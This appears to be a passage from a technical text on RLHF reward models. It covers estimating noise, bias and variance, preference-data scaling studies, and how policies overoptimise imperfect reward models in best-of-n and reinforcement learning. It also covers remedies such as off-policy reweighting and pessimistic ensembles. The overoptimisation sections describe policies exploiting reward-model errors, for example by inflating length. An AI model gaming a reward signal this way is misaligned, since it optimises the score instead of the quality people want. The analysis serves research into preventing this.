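4. Record the probability each model gives for each test pair, compute the three estimates below, and average them over pairs.

For a pair with $m$ labels, let $\bar y$ be the share of labels that favour A and $\bar q$ the mean of the $k$ predictions. The estimates of noise and variance are

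$$\hat N=\frac{m}{m-1}\,\bar y(1-\bar y),\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\hat p_j-\bar q)^2.$$

Measuring each spread around the average of the same few values underestimates it, and dividing by $m-1$ and $k-1$ corrects for this. With two labels per pair, the average of $\hat N$ is half the rate at which raters disagree.

The apparent squared bias, $(\bar y-\bar q)^2$, has the opposite problem. Even if the models had no bias, $\bar y$ would miss $p$ by chance, with variance $N/m$, and $\bar q$ would miss the average over all possible models, with variance $V/k$. Both misses widen the gap between them, so the corrected estimate is

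$$\hat B=(\bar y-\bar q)^2-\frac{\hat N}{m}-\frac{\hat V}{k}.$$

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on benchmark scores, makes the same kind of correction when it estimates how much AI systems differ in ability. Estimated abilities are more spread out than true ones, so the chapter subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. It also explains that repeats are necessary because a single answer to each question can't separate a real weakness on that question from bad luck. The same problem arises when a preference pair has only one label.

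The estimate for a single pair is nearly useless. Suppose seven of ten raters pick A in the admissions pair, and the four models from the earlier example are a sample from many possible ones. Subtracting corrections of 0.0233 for the labels and 0.0021 for the models from the apparent squared bias of 0.0025 gives a $\hat B$ of −0.023. Negative values must be kept when averaging over pairs, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

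### A worked example

Suppose a team has 1,000 test pairs with five labels each, and four reward models trained on separate samples of 50,000 pairs. Two raters labeling the same pair disagree 28 percent of the time, so the noise is half that, 0.140. The average variance between models is 0.012, and the average squared gap between label share and mean prediction is 0.055.

| Part | Before correction | Correction | After correction |
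|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.112 | +0.028 | 0.140 |
| Squared bias | 0.055 | −0.028 − 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Variance | 0.009 | +0.003 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.176 | 0 | 0.176 |

The total is the average Brier score of one model against one label. The corrections only move error between the parts, but without them the squared bias would look more than twice as large as it is.

If the gaps are roughly normal, the standard error of the 0.024 estimate is about 0.0025 with 1,000 test pairs and 0.008 with 100. These figures don't include the uncertainty from having only four runs. A bad run tends to be bad on many pairs, so adding test pairs doesn't make up for having few runs. In the worst case, where a run's deviations are perfectly correlated across pairs, the variance estimate from four runs has a standard error of about 80 percent of its value.

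Most teams have one dataset and can't draw fresh samples, so they usually use the bootstrap, which draws pairs from that dataset with replacement until the resample is as large as the original. This gives a reasonable estimate of variance for simple models, but subtracting $\hat V/k$ is no longer enough to correct the squared bias. The resampled models scatter around the model that the full dataset would produce, so averaging them doesn't remove the effect of sampling error in that dataset. The team also has to subtract all of the variance that comes from the data. To estimate that variance, the team can train several models on one resample with different seeds and subtract their variance from the total. If the result is 0.008, the squared bias in the example falls from 0.024 to 0.016.

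A bootstrap resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct pairs, and the repeated pairs may encourage a large network to memorise labels. Training on two non-overlapping halves of the data avoids the repeats, but it gives estimates of bias and variance for a dataset half the size. For a linear head, the variance due to the data would be about half as large with the full dataset.

The split is harder to estimate in log loss, except for the variance term, which depends only on the models' predictions. The true entropy for the admissions pair is 0.61, but computing it from five labels gives 0.49 on average. No formula based on a fixed number of labels removes this error for every $p$. Teams that train with log loss can still use the Brier score for the split.

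### Learning curves and their limit

To predict what a larger model or dataset would bring, researchers train models of several sizes on different amounts of data and fit a curve to the test loss. A common form is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

From here on, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of preference pairs. The other letters are constants to fit. If $\beta=0.5$, quadrupling the number of pairs halves the last term. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the loss approaches $E$.

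Besides label noise, $E$ contains any bias that scale doesn't remove and any remaining spread between seeds. In the example of the fluent wrong answer, the model trained on raters who missed the mistake levels off at a Brier score of 0.39 when scored against raters who check, and 0.23 of that is squared bias.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *LLMs on the Line*. They give the limit, $E$, one subscript for the test set and another for the training data, whereas a pure noise floor would depend only on the test set and the model's inputs. They studied language model pretraining, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relation between training and test loss, while model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect on it.

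The other two terms aren't bias and variance either. For a linear head without a penalty, the $k/(2n)$ rule implies that sampling variance shrinks in proportion to $1/D$, so $\beta$ would be 1. If the fitted $\beta$ is much smaller, the extra data is probably also reducing bias, for example by teaching the model rarer features.

$E$ is hard to estimate precisely, even when used only as a forecast. The table compares $0.550+0.100\,x^{-0.5}$ with $0.489+0.159\,x^{-0.25}$, where $x$ is the number of pairs in units of 10,000.

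| Preference pairs | Loss with β = 0.5 | Loss with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 0.621 | 0.623 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| 80,000 | 0.585 | 0.584 |
| Limit | 0.550 | 0.489 |

Variation between seeds can easily hide differences of 0.002. If the entropy estimated from repeated labels is 0.49, one curve would imply that scale removes all the bias, and the other that a bias of 0.06 remains. So a team should measure the noise with repeated labels rather than estimate it from a curve.

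Bai and colleagues published an early curve for accuracy in 2022. For their helpfulness data, they found roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\,\log\frac{N}{10^{11}}+0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

They don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, ten times as many pairs add 3.5 percentage points and ten times as many parameters add 1.6. If it is 10, the gains are 1.5 and 0.7 points. The formula has no upper limit, so it can't hold indefinitely and can't be used to estimate the noise. It also didn't fit a dataset of summary comparisons, where performance changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and several billion parameters. They trained for a single epoch and measured the effect of dataset size from the accuracy at successive points in one run. This takes much less compute than separate runs but gives no estimate of the variance between them.

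### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended such curves to 15 million preference pairs in *WorldPM*. The pairs come from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the preferred answer is the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked log loss on 12 test sets.

| Kind of test | How the better response was determined | Test loss as training data grew |
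|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | The worse response is off-topic, incomplete or contains an error | Fell at every model size |
| Objective (6 sets) | Known answers or program tests | 1.5B: no set improved. 7B: fell slightly on two sets and rose on some harder ones. 72B: fell on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators (HelpSteer2), or GPT-4 with human checks | Flattened early or rose at every model size |

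The objective results show that a fitted limit can be misleading. All three models had the same labels and therefore the same noise floor, but only the largest kept improving as more data was added. A curve fitted to the 1.5B model alone would have overestimated the limit and hidden a bias that a larger model could reduce.

The formula can fit a rising loss only if $A$ or $B$ is negative. The training loss of the 72B model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which a smooth curve fitted to earlier points would not have predicted. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the model had found a better representation of preferences, but it occurred in only one run.

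### Why the subjective curves flattened

The simplest explanation, label noise, doesn't seem to fit. Noise in the test labels adds the same expected loss at every point on a curve, so it can't make the loss rise, and it can't flatten the curve until the model is close to the lowest loss the noise allows. The models don't seem to have been that close. On the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the 72B model reached 68.3 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on about 800,000 general preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.3 percent for an 8B model on what appears to be the same test. Unless the 8B model's training data, which came from more than 40 public sources, overlapped with the test, the 72B model had plenty of room to improve.

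Noise in the training votes doesn't explain the plateau well either. Answers separated by one or two votes should have noisier labels than answers separated by 11 or more, but models trained on the two groups scored 63.1 and 62.5 percent on the Arena comparisons.

Wang and colleagues argue that forum votes that look wrong express real preferences. They selected pairs whose votes contradicted another reward model and trained new models on them. These scored about 38 percent on the Arena comparisons, as far below chance as the usual 62 percent is above it. But this would happen even if the votes were random, because keeping only the votes that contradict a reward model produces a dataset that teaches the opposite of that model's preferences.

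The researchers attribute the plateau to style. On held-out StackExchange pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy was 82 percent early in training and stayed there. Where voters preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57 percent and rose steadily. The models were learning to rely less on length, which would lower their scores on any test whose labels favour long answers.

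To test this, the group fitted the test labels to a weighted sum of the model's reward difference and the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. With style accounted for, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on all but GPT-4's labels, so style had hidden some of the benefit of model size. More data still showed no benefit, which the researchers call an open question. The fit also rescales the reward differences, so a general drift towards overconfidence can't fully explain the missing benefit. On HelpSteer2, correcting for style made hardly any difference, although the loss had flattened there too.

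That leaves a broader conflict between what StackExchange voters reward and what the test raters reward, and length is only the easiest part of it to measure. Fine-tuning results support this. When the 72B model was fine-tuned on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, starting from the forum-trained version instead of the ordinary one raised accuracy on the Arena comparisons from 62.2 to 65.5 percent. The model had evidently learned something from the forum data that was relevant to Arena users' choices, and a small number of labels closer to theirs made it usable. The best amount of forum training also differed between two benchmarks scored by AI judges. When the 72B model picked among 256 responses, its picks did best on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million training pairs, but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers.

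Conflicting labels therefore seem the most likely main cause, which makes the plateau mostly bias relative to the test raters. The study doesn't include the experiment needed to confirm this, which would collect repeated labels on the subjective tests to locate the noise floor and add a second learning curve for models trained on labels from the same raters as the test. If the second curve kept falling, the conflict would be the cause.

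### Curated and uncurated pairs

The Skywork experiments support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues started with a seed set of about 80,000 pairs and added public preference data, much of it labelled by AI systems. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the average benchmark score above the seed model's, but the score kept rising as they added curated pairs. To curate the data, annotators checked some labels, language models checked others using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. In the final training run, the first 290,000 or so curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed helped further.

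Random errors alone probably don't explain why the uncurated data failed. Even with 30 percent of labels flipped, 12 million pairs with nearly even preferences carry about as much information as 1.9 million clean ones, and that is more than 20 times the seed set. Shared errors, or preferences that differ from those in the benchmarks, fit the result better because more data doesn't average them out.

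A smaller experiment varied what the annotators had to work with. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Seed data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs judged from the conversation alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs judged with notes, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

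Models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before annotation, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance and the gain of 1.1 isn't far above that difference. The gain of 3.2 is clearly larger. Since the raters were the same, better information probably corrected mistakes they would otherwise have made in the same direction. It may also have made each rater more consistent, but the benchmark average doesn't measure that. In a related comparison, filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3.

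### From symptom to likely cause

A reward model that scores well on a test set may not do as well on other responses. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve. Bai and colleagues' reward model was well calibrated on held-out helpfulness comparisons, but it substantially overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the policies trained against it. They attribute this partly to the model's errors on the policies' own responses, but also to differences in the conversations and to adding up score differences across several comparisons.

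The causes in the table are starting points, since the same symptom can have more than one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss is well above training loss | Variance from memorised labels, or test pairs unlike the training pairs | Measure loss on held-out pairs from the training mix. If the gap remains, stop training earlier and see whether it shrinks |
| Models with different seeds disagree | Variance from the scoring head's starting weights or the data order | Average several runs. Averaging $k$ predictions should lower the Brier score by about $V(1-1/k)$ |
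| Loss levels off above the noise floor | Bias from limited capacity, or from training labels that conflict with the test labels | Try a larger base model, then try training labels from the test raters. Average several runs to rule out seed variance |
| Loss levels off at the noise floor | Label noise, since the model predicts these raters as well as its inputs allow | Have more careful raters relabel some pairs, because errors that training and test raters share are invisible here |
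| Test scores are good but results in use are poor | Bias on responses the test doesn't cover, or mistakes the test raters share | Have careful raters compare responses from the current policy, including those with the highest reward scores |

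## What each kind of error does when a policy is optimised

Bias and variance are defined over many hypothetical training runs, but a developer optimises the policy against one trained model. Leaving aside the constant that comparisons don't determine, that model's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(x,y)+v(x,y).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the bias, and $v$ is this run's deviation from the average run. Both errors are fixed once the reward model is trained. If the model overrates long answers by half a point, the policy can gain that half point whenever it writes a long answer, whether the error comes from $b$ or from $v$. A second training run would have a different $v$, but this policy is optimised only against the first run's reward model.

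Label noise has no term of its own because the policy receives scores and no new labels. It affects the policy only through the reward model's training, where independent errors add to $v$ and uncorrected flips add to $b$. A generative judge that samples its verdicts adds new noise with each one, but reinforcement learning averages out much of that noise over many responses.

### Error that wastes selection

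Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, so the response that best-of-16 selects has an average score of 1.766 × √2, or about 2.50. Its true reward averages 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the reward model had no error.

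The true value is half the score because true reward makes up half the variance of the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If the true reward and the error $e$ are independent and normal with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb E[r^*\mid\hat r]=\hat r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Expected true reward is the same fraction of the score at every score, so a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. With 100 samples, the selected response has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77, which a perfect reward model would achieve with 16 samples. This kind of error wastes samples and makes the score too optimistic, but selecting for higher scores never lowers expected quality.

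If bias and variance between runs each make up half of the error variance, averaging four independently trained models lowers the total error variance from 1 to 0.625. The selected response is then worth 1.39. Averaging more models can't raise this above 1.44, and bias accounts for the remaining gap to 1.77.

### Error that makes quality fall

Overoptimisation, in which the score rises while true quality falls, needs a different pattern of error. The table shows the average true reward of the selected response for three reward models. The first has the normal error from the example above. The second is exact, except that it overrates a random 1 percent of responses by 10 points. The third is exact, except that it gives a score of 5 to an unusual kind of response that has a true reward of −2 and makes up 1 percent of all responses.

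| Samples, n | Independent normal error | Random 1% overrated by 10 | Bad 1% scored at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.83 | −1.63 |

The first two models have almost the same error variance, about 1. The second model's errors are also independent of quality, but they are heavy-tailed, with most at zero and a few huge. Once the samples include an overrated response, that response is selected regardless of its quality, so the quality of the selected response drops back towards the average. With thousands of samples, quality would rise again because the model could choose among many overrated responses.

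In the third model, the error is associated with low quality, so the selected response is worse than a random one. This would be hard to detect by testing on random pairs, because the model ranks about 98 percent of them correctly, compared with 75 percent for the model with normal error. Its error variance of 0.49 is also the lowest of the three.

If quality and error are jointly normal, expected quality changes linearly with the score whatever their correlation, so it either rises throughout or falls from the start. For quality to rise and then fall, the error must be larger, or differently related to quality, among the highest-scoring responses.

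The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. For the third model, a weight of 2 raises the unusual kind from 1 to 10 percent of responses, and the average true reward is 0.26. The unusual kind rises to 48 percent at a weight of 1, with an average of −0.43, and to 97 percent at a weight of 0.5, with an average of −1.87.

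### A fall without any label noise

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation without label noise. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a policy against each model. The policies' gold scores first rose and later fell.

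They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.84 when $n$ is 16. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed it with up to 60,000 samples.

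The noise floor in this experiment was zero, so overoptimisation doesn't require noisy labels. The remaining error comes from variance due to limited data and from bias, partly because most of the reward models were much smaller than the gold model. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. Four passes over the same comparisons changed nothing, while one pass over four times as many helped substantially, which suggests that the models lacked information rather than training steps. The researchers also point out that independent normal error can't explain the fall in gold score.

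In the reinforcement-learning runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", penalising drift from the original policy worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from that policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The paper cautions that this result may depend on its training settings.

Methods that tune the policy directly on preference pairs, without training a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also accurately relates drift to win rates for these methods.

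### Noisy raters in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did find that label noise changed the outcome of optimising a policy. In *AlpacaFarm*, they built a simulator in which prompted language models replace human raters. They collected preferences on 10,000 instructions from three sources: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated raters with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random, and a single GPT-4 prompt. All the policies started from LLaMA 7B, a small open model of the time. To measure noise, they checked how often one held-out label disagreed with the majority of three others.

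| Source of labels | Held-out disagreement | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| The same 13 raters, no flips | 0.26 | No (best-of-n only) |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued when the labels came from crowdworkers or the noisy pool, but kept rising with the GPT-4 prompt, even when best-of-n used 1,024 samples. Flipping some of the GPT-4 labels also seemed to produce a fall, though a weaker one than flipping labels in the pool.

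The comparison between the pool with and without flips is the most informative because only the noise changed. It shows that label noise can cause overoptimisation with a dataset of this size, probably by increasing variance. When preferences are close to even, flipping a quarter of the labels leaves about as much information as 2,500 clean labels, and flipping 35 percent leaves about as much as 900. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A smaller dataset of clean labels might therefore have produced the same fall, but Dubois and colleagues didn't test one.

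It is less clear that noise explains the fall with human labels. The researchers tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent, and chose 25 because it was the lowest that produced overoptimisation. The simulated curves therefore resemble the human ones partly because of that choice. The human disagreement of 0.35 also lies between 0.26, which produced no fall, and 0.43, which did.

The judges matter as well. People evaluated the policies trained on human labels, the pool without flips evaluated those trained on its noisy labels, and the GPT-4 prompt evaluated its own. Any preference that raters and judges share counts as quality in this design. When people judged policies from all three sources, the results were different:

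| Policy | Human win rate against a reference model |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44% |
| Trained on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| Trained on the GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Trained on human labels | 55% |

The GPT-4 labels disagreed with each other less than a third as much as the human labels did, but training on the human labels produced the better policy. The likely reason is bias, because the GPT-4 labels differed slightly but consistently from the crowdworkers' preferences. Lower noise did help among the simulated raters, since training on the noisy simulated labels gave no improvement.

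The policies also began writing longer responses, which noise doesn't explain. Crowdworkers chose the longer response only 62 percent of the time, but 40 steps of reinforcement learning on their labels raised the average length from 278 to 683 characters.

### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the best achievable gain depends on both the number of comparisons, $M$, and the divergence the policy may use, $K$. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

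$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Two limits produce the minimum. The first is the divergence $K$ allowed to the policy, which restricts how strongly it can favour good responses. For normal rewards, this caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-16 the cap is 1.92, and a perfect reward model achieves 1.77. The second limit is the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which are relevant to a given prompt, and the labels provide no information about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

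Gains therefore grow slowly with more data. If $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.001$, the data limit is 2.47 with 10,000 comparisons and 3.90 with a million. Some datasets and reward models reach the same order of growth, so gains scale as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$ up to constant factors. The same scaling holds for noisy Bradley–Terry labels, though the constant then depends on the noise.

In earlier work, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to how quality rises and then falls as a policy drifts under a particular reward model, but found no equally clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues give the highest gain that a given amount of data can support. Their formula levels off instead of falling because it assumes an ideal reward model, which scores each response at its expected true reward given all the labels. In the selection example, such a model would halve every score and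 correctly predict a true reward of 1.25. Real training doesn't guarantee scores like these, so a policy can still drift past the point where quality peaks.

They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On 128 new prompts, they measured the highest gold reward reached with any number of samples up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in that peak.

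They then drew labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels. The square-root trend still explained 95 to 96 percent of the variation in the two smaller models. A logarithm fitted the noisy results about equally well, so they are stronger evidence of slow, steady improvement with more data than of an exact square root. A good fit also doesn't show that the noise was harmless, because noise could have changed the curve's height without changing its shape.

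These results are compatible with AlpacaFarm's. Bradley–Terry noise mostly flips labels on close pairs and matches what the training loss assumes, so it adds variance but not bias. AlpacaFarm's noise flips labels on clear and close pairs alike. Aouad and colleagues also measured only the peak of each curve, so their fit excludes any later fall, and they used up to 30 times as many comparisons. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so part of the gain may come from a wider range of prompts.

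The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow like $\log M$, but this doesn't determine its size. With 10,000 comparisons and $p=1$, a budget of $\ln M$ would be 9.2, enough for best-of-n with about 27,000 samples. In AlpacaFarm, with about 10,000 comparisons, the best number of samples was around 16.

### Responses that training did not cover

Best-of-$n$ can make any response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the original policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can move the policy to responses that rarely appeared in the training pairs. The reward model's bias may be far larger there, as it was for the robot that learned to move a spoon behind a person's head.

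Suppose that the best answers to a prompt are about 300 words long, and that quality declines as answers get shorter or longer than this. The original policy writes between 100 and 250 words, and the reward model can only learn a linear function of length. It learns that longer is better, which is correct for every pair it has seen, and reinforcement learning then pushes answers to 600 words. Another million pairs from the original policy would only make the estimate of the slope more precise.

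*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses overoptimisation by starting from the fact that training finds the reward model with the lowest loss on the original policy's responses. If no model of the chosen type fits the true reward everywhere, a different model will generally be best for the current policy's responses. The resulting error remains even with unlimited data, so it is bias relative to the new responses.

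Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old pairs with new weights. If $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a pair with responses $y_A$ and $y_B$ gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_A\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_B\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_A\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_B\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B as the policy that generated the pair, the pair's loss is multiplied by 1.5. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the loss on pairs from the current policy, so nobody has to collect new labels.

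Weighting the pairs increases variance. Suppose 9,990 pairs have a weight of 0.5 and 10 have a weight of 500. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 10,000 pairs are as informative as about 40 equally weighted ones. Weighting also cannot supply information about 600-word answers if no pair contains one.

In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries averaged 62.9 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6 percent with two rounds of retraining, over three seeds. A gold reward model was the judge. It isn't clear how much the weights contributed. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the drift penalty after each round to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the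 original one. In a single-seed ablation, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent.

Retraining may also help because it replaces the old model's run-specific errors with new ones that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the ablation doesn't include it.

### Pessimism and variance-aware training

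Another approach lowers the score of a response when several reward models disagree about it. The developer can take the minimum of the models' scores, or the mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Take the unusual responses from the table, which are worth −2, and an ensemble of five models:

| Models that score the response 5 instead of −2 | Mean score | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
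| 1 of 5 | −0.6 | −2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2.2 | −2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging is enough in the first row. In the second, a mean of 2.2 would still beat the best ordinary response in most samples of 16, but the minimum would not. In the third, the error is pure bias, so pessimism does not help. The ensembles described earlier that still taught policies to overuse lists had this problem.

Pessimism can also favour a worse response when the models have no bias. If five models score an excellent response at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, taking the minimum score ranks it below a mediocre response that all five score at 1.5.

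*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* puts the variance into the drift penalty instead. With $s^2(x,y)$ as the variance of the models' scores for a response, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,s^2(x,y)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Solving this shows that a response becomes more likely than before only if its score exceeds $c+\beta s^2$, where $c$ is a constant for each prompt. If $c=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a response with variance 1 must score above 1.5, and one with variance 4 must score above 3. The paper's own solution makes the new probability proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\hat r/(\beta s^2)}$, which leaves out $c$. That can't be exact, because adding 5 to every score would then change the policy, which it shouldn't.

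The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary penalty. A ten-head ensemble supplied the scores, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. With this method, 5 percent of policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 29 percent with the ordinary penalty. The average true reward was 0.34 with this method and 0.31 with the ordinary penalty, a difference small enough to be chance.

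The benefit depends on how much the variance differs between responses. In another experiment, the researchers had a language model give a range for each score and narrowed the allowed scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which made the variances more similar. The ordinary policies' rewards had 4.5 times the variance of the variance-aware policies' rewards with the widest scale, and 1.8 times with the narrowest. If every response had the same variance, the method would be an ordinary drift penalty with a different weight.

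Some of the reduction in risk, the paper's main result, may come from a stronger penalty overall. As the paper writes the two objectives, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 and the variance-aware one has a weight of $s^2$, and the median variance of the ensemble's raw scores on RewardBench was around 4. Comparing the two methods at equal drift would show whether the stronger penalty contributes. The theory also assumes that the scores are correct on average, so it does not cover bias.

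### When a more accurate reward model is a worse teacher

Low error in a reward model doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn quickly from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the spread of one reward model's scores over the responses a policy is likely to write. This spread is useful, unlike variance between training runs.

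Suppose a policy writes response A 49.9 percent of the time, B 49.9 percent and C 0.2 percent, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, so it ranks every pair correctly. A second scores them 1, −1 and 0, so it gets B and C the wrong way round. If each response has its own adjustable logit and training follows the exact gradient, true reward initially rises at a rate of

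$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(\hat r_y-\bar r)(r^*_y-\bar r^*),$$

where the bars denote averages under the policy. This is 0.0025 for the first model and 0.249 for the second. The less accurate model teaches about 100 times faster at the start because it clearly separates the two responses that the policy actually writes. The first model spends almost its whole range on a response that the policy almost never writes.

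Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that, for policies with one logit per response, training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward because the learned model produced higher reward variance.

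This affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A developer can't fix it by multiplying all the scores by a constant, because the first model already uses the full range from −1 to 1. The effect depends on how far apart the scores are for responses the policy is likely to write, and that changes with the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can need different reward models, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which reward model will train a given policy fastest.

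## Choosing between more labels, better labels and better models

In the worked example with 1,000 test pairs, the reward model's Brier score included 0.024 of squared bias and 0.012 of variance. Suppose the training data cause 0.008 of the variance and the random seeds cause 0.004. Doubling the 50,000 training pairs would halve the variance from the data, lowering the score by 0.004. Training three more models on the same pairs and averaging all four would lower it by 0.003. If a labelled pair costs a dollar, the developer pays $50,000 to lower the score by 0.001 more than three extra training runs would, though four models also cost four times as much to run. Neither option changes the squared bias, which is two thirds of the error a developer could remove. Better labels or a larger base model might reduce it, and the earlier table of symptoms helps to tell which.

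### New pairs or repeat labels

A developer with money for 12,000 labels can label 12,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs three times. For a linear scoring head under Bradley–Terry, each label adds $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the matrix $S$, whose inverse is the covariance of the learned weights, where $x$ is the feature difference between the two responses. A repeat label adds the same term as a label on a new pair with the same $x$ and $p$. A label on a pair that differs in other features would reduce variance where the existing data are thin. Repeats therefore have no advantage over equally informative new pairs, and they cover less of the feature space. They also aren't necessary for convergence. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network on fixed embeddings recovers a sufficiently smooth reward, up to a constant, as pairs accumulate, even if raters compare each pair only once.

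Repeats do worse still if pairs differ in ways that the features miss. Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters prefer a response that cites a source over one that doesn't. The preference probability averages 0.70 but varies between pairs with variance $\tau^2=0.07$, and the average label noise within a pair is $\nu=0.14$. With $n$ pairs and $m$ labels on each, the variance of the estimate is

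$$\frac{\tau^2+\nu/m}{n}.$$

Labelling 4,000 pairs three times gives a variance two thirds higher than labelling 12,000 pairs once.

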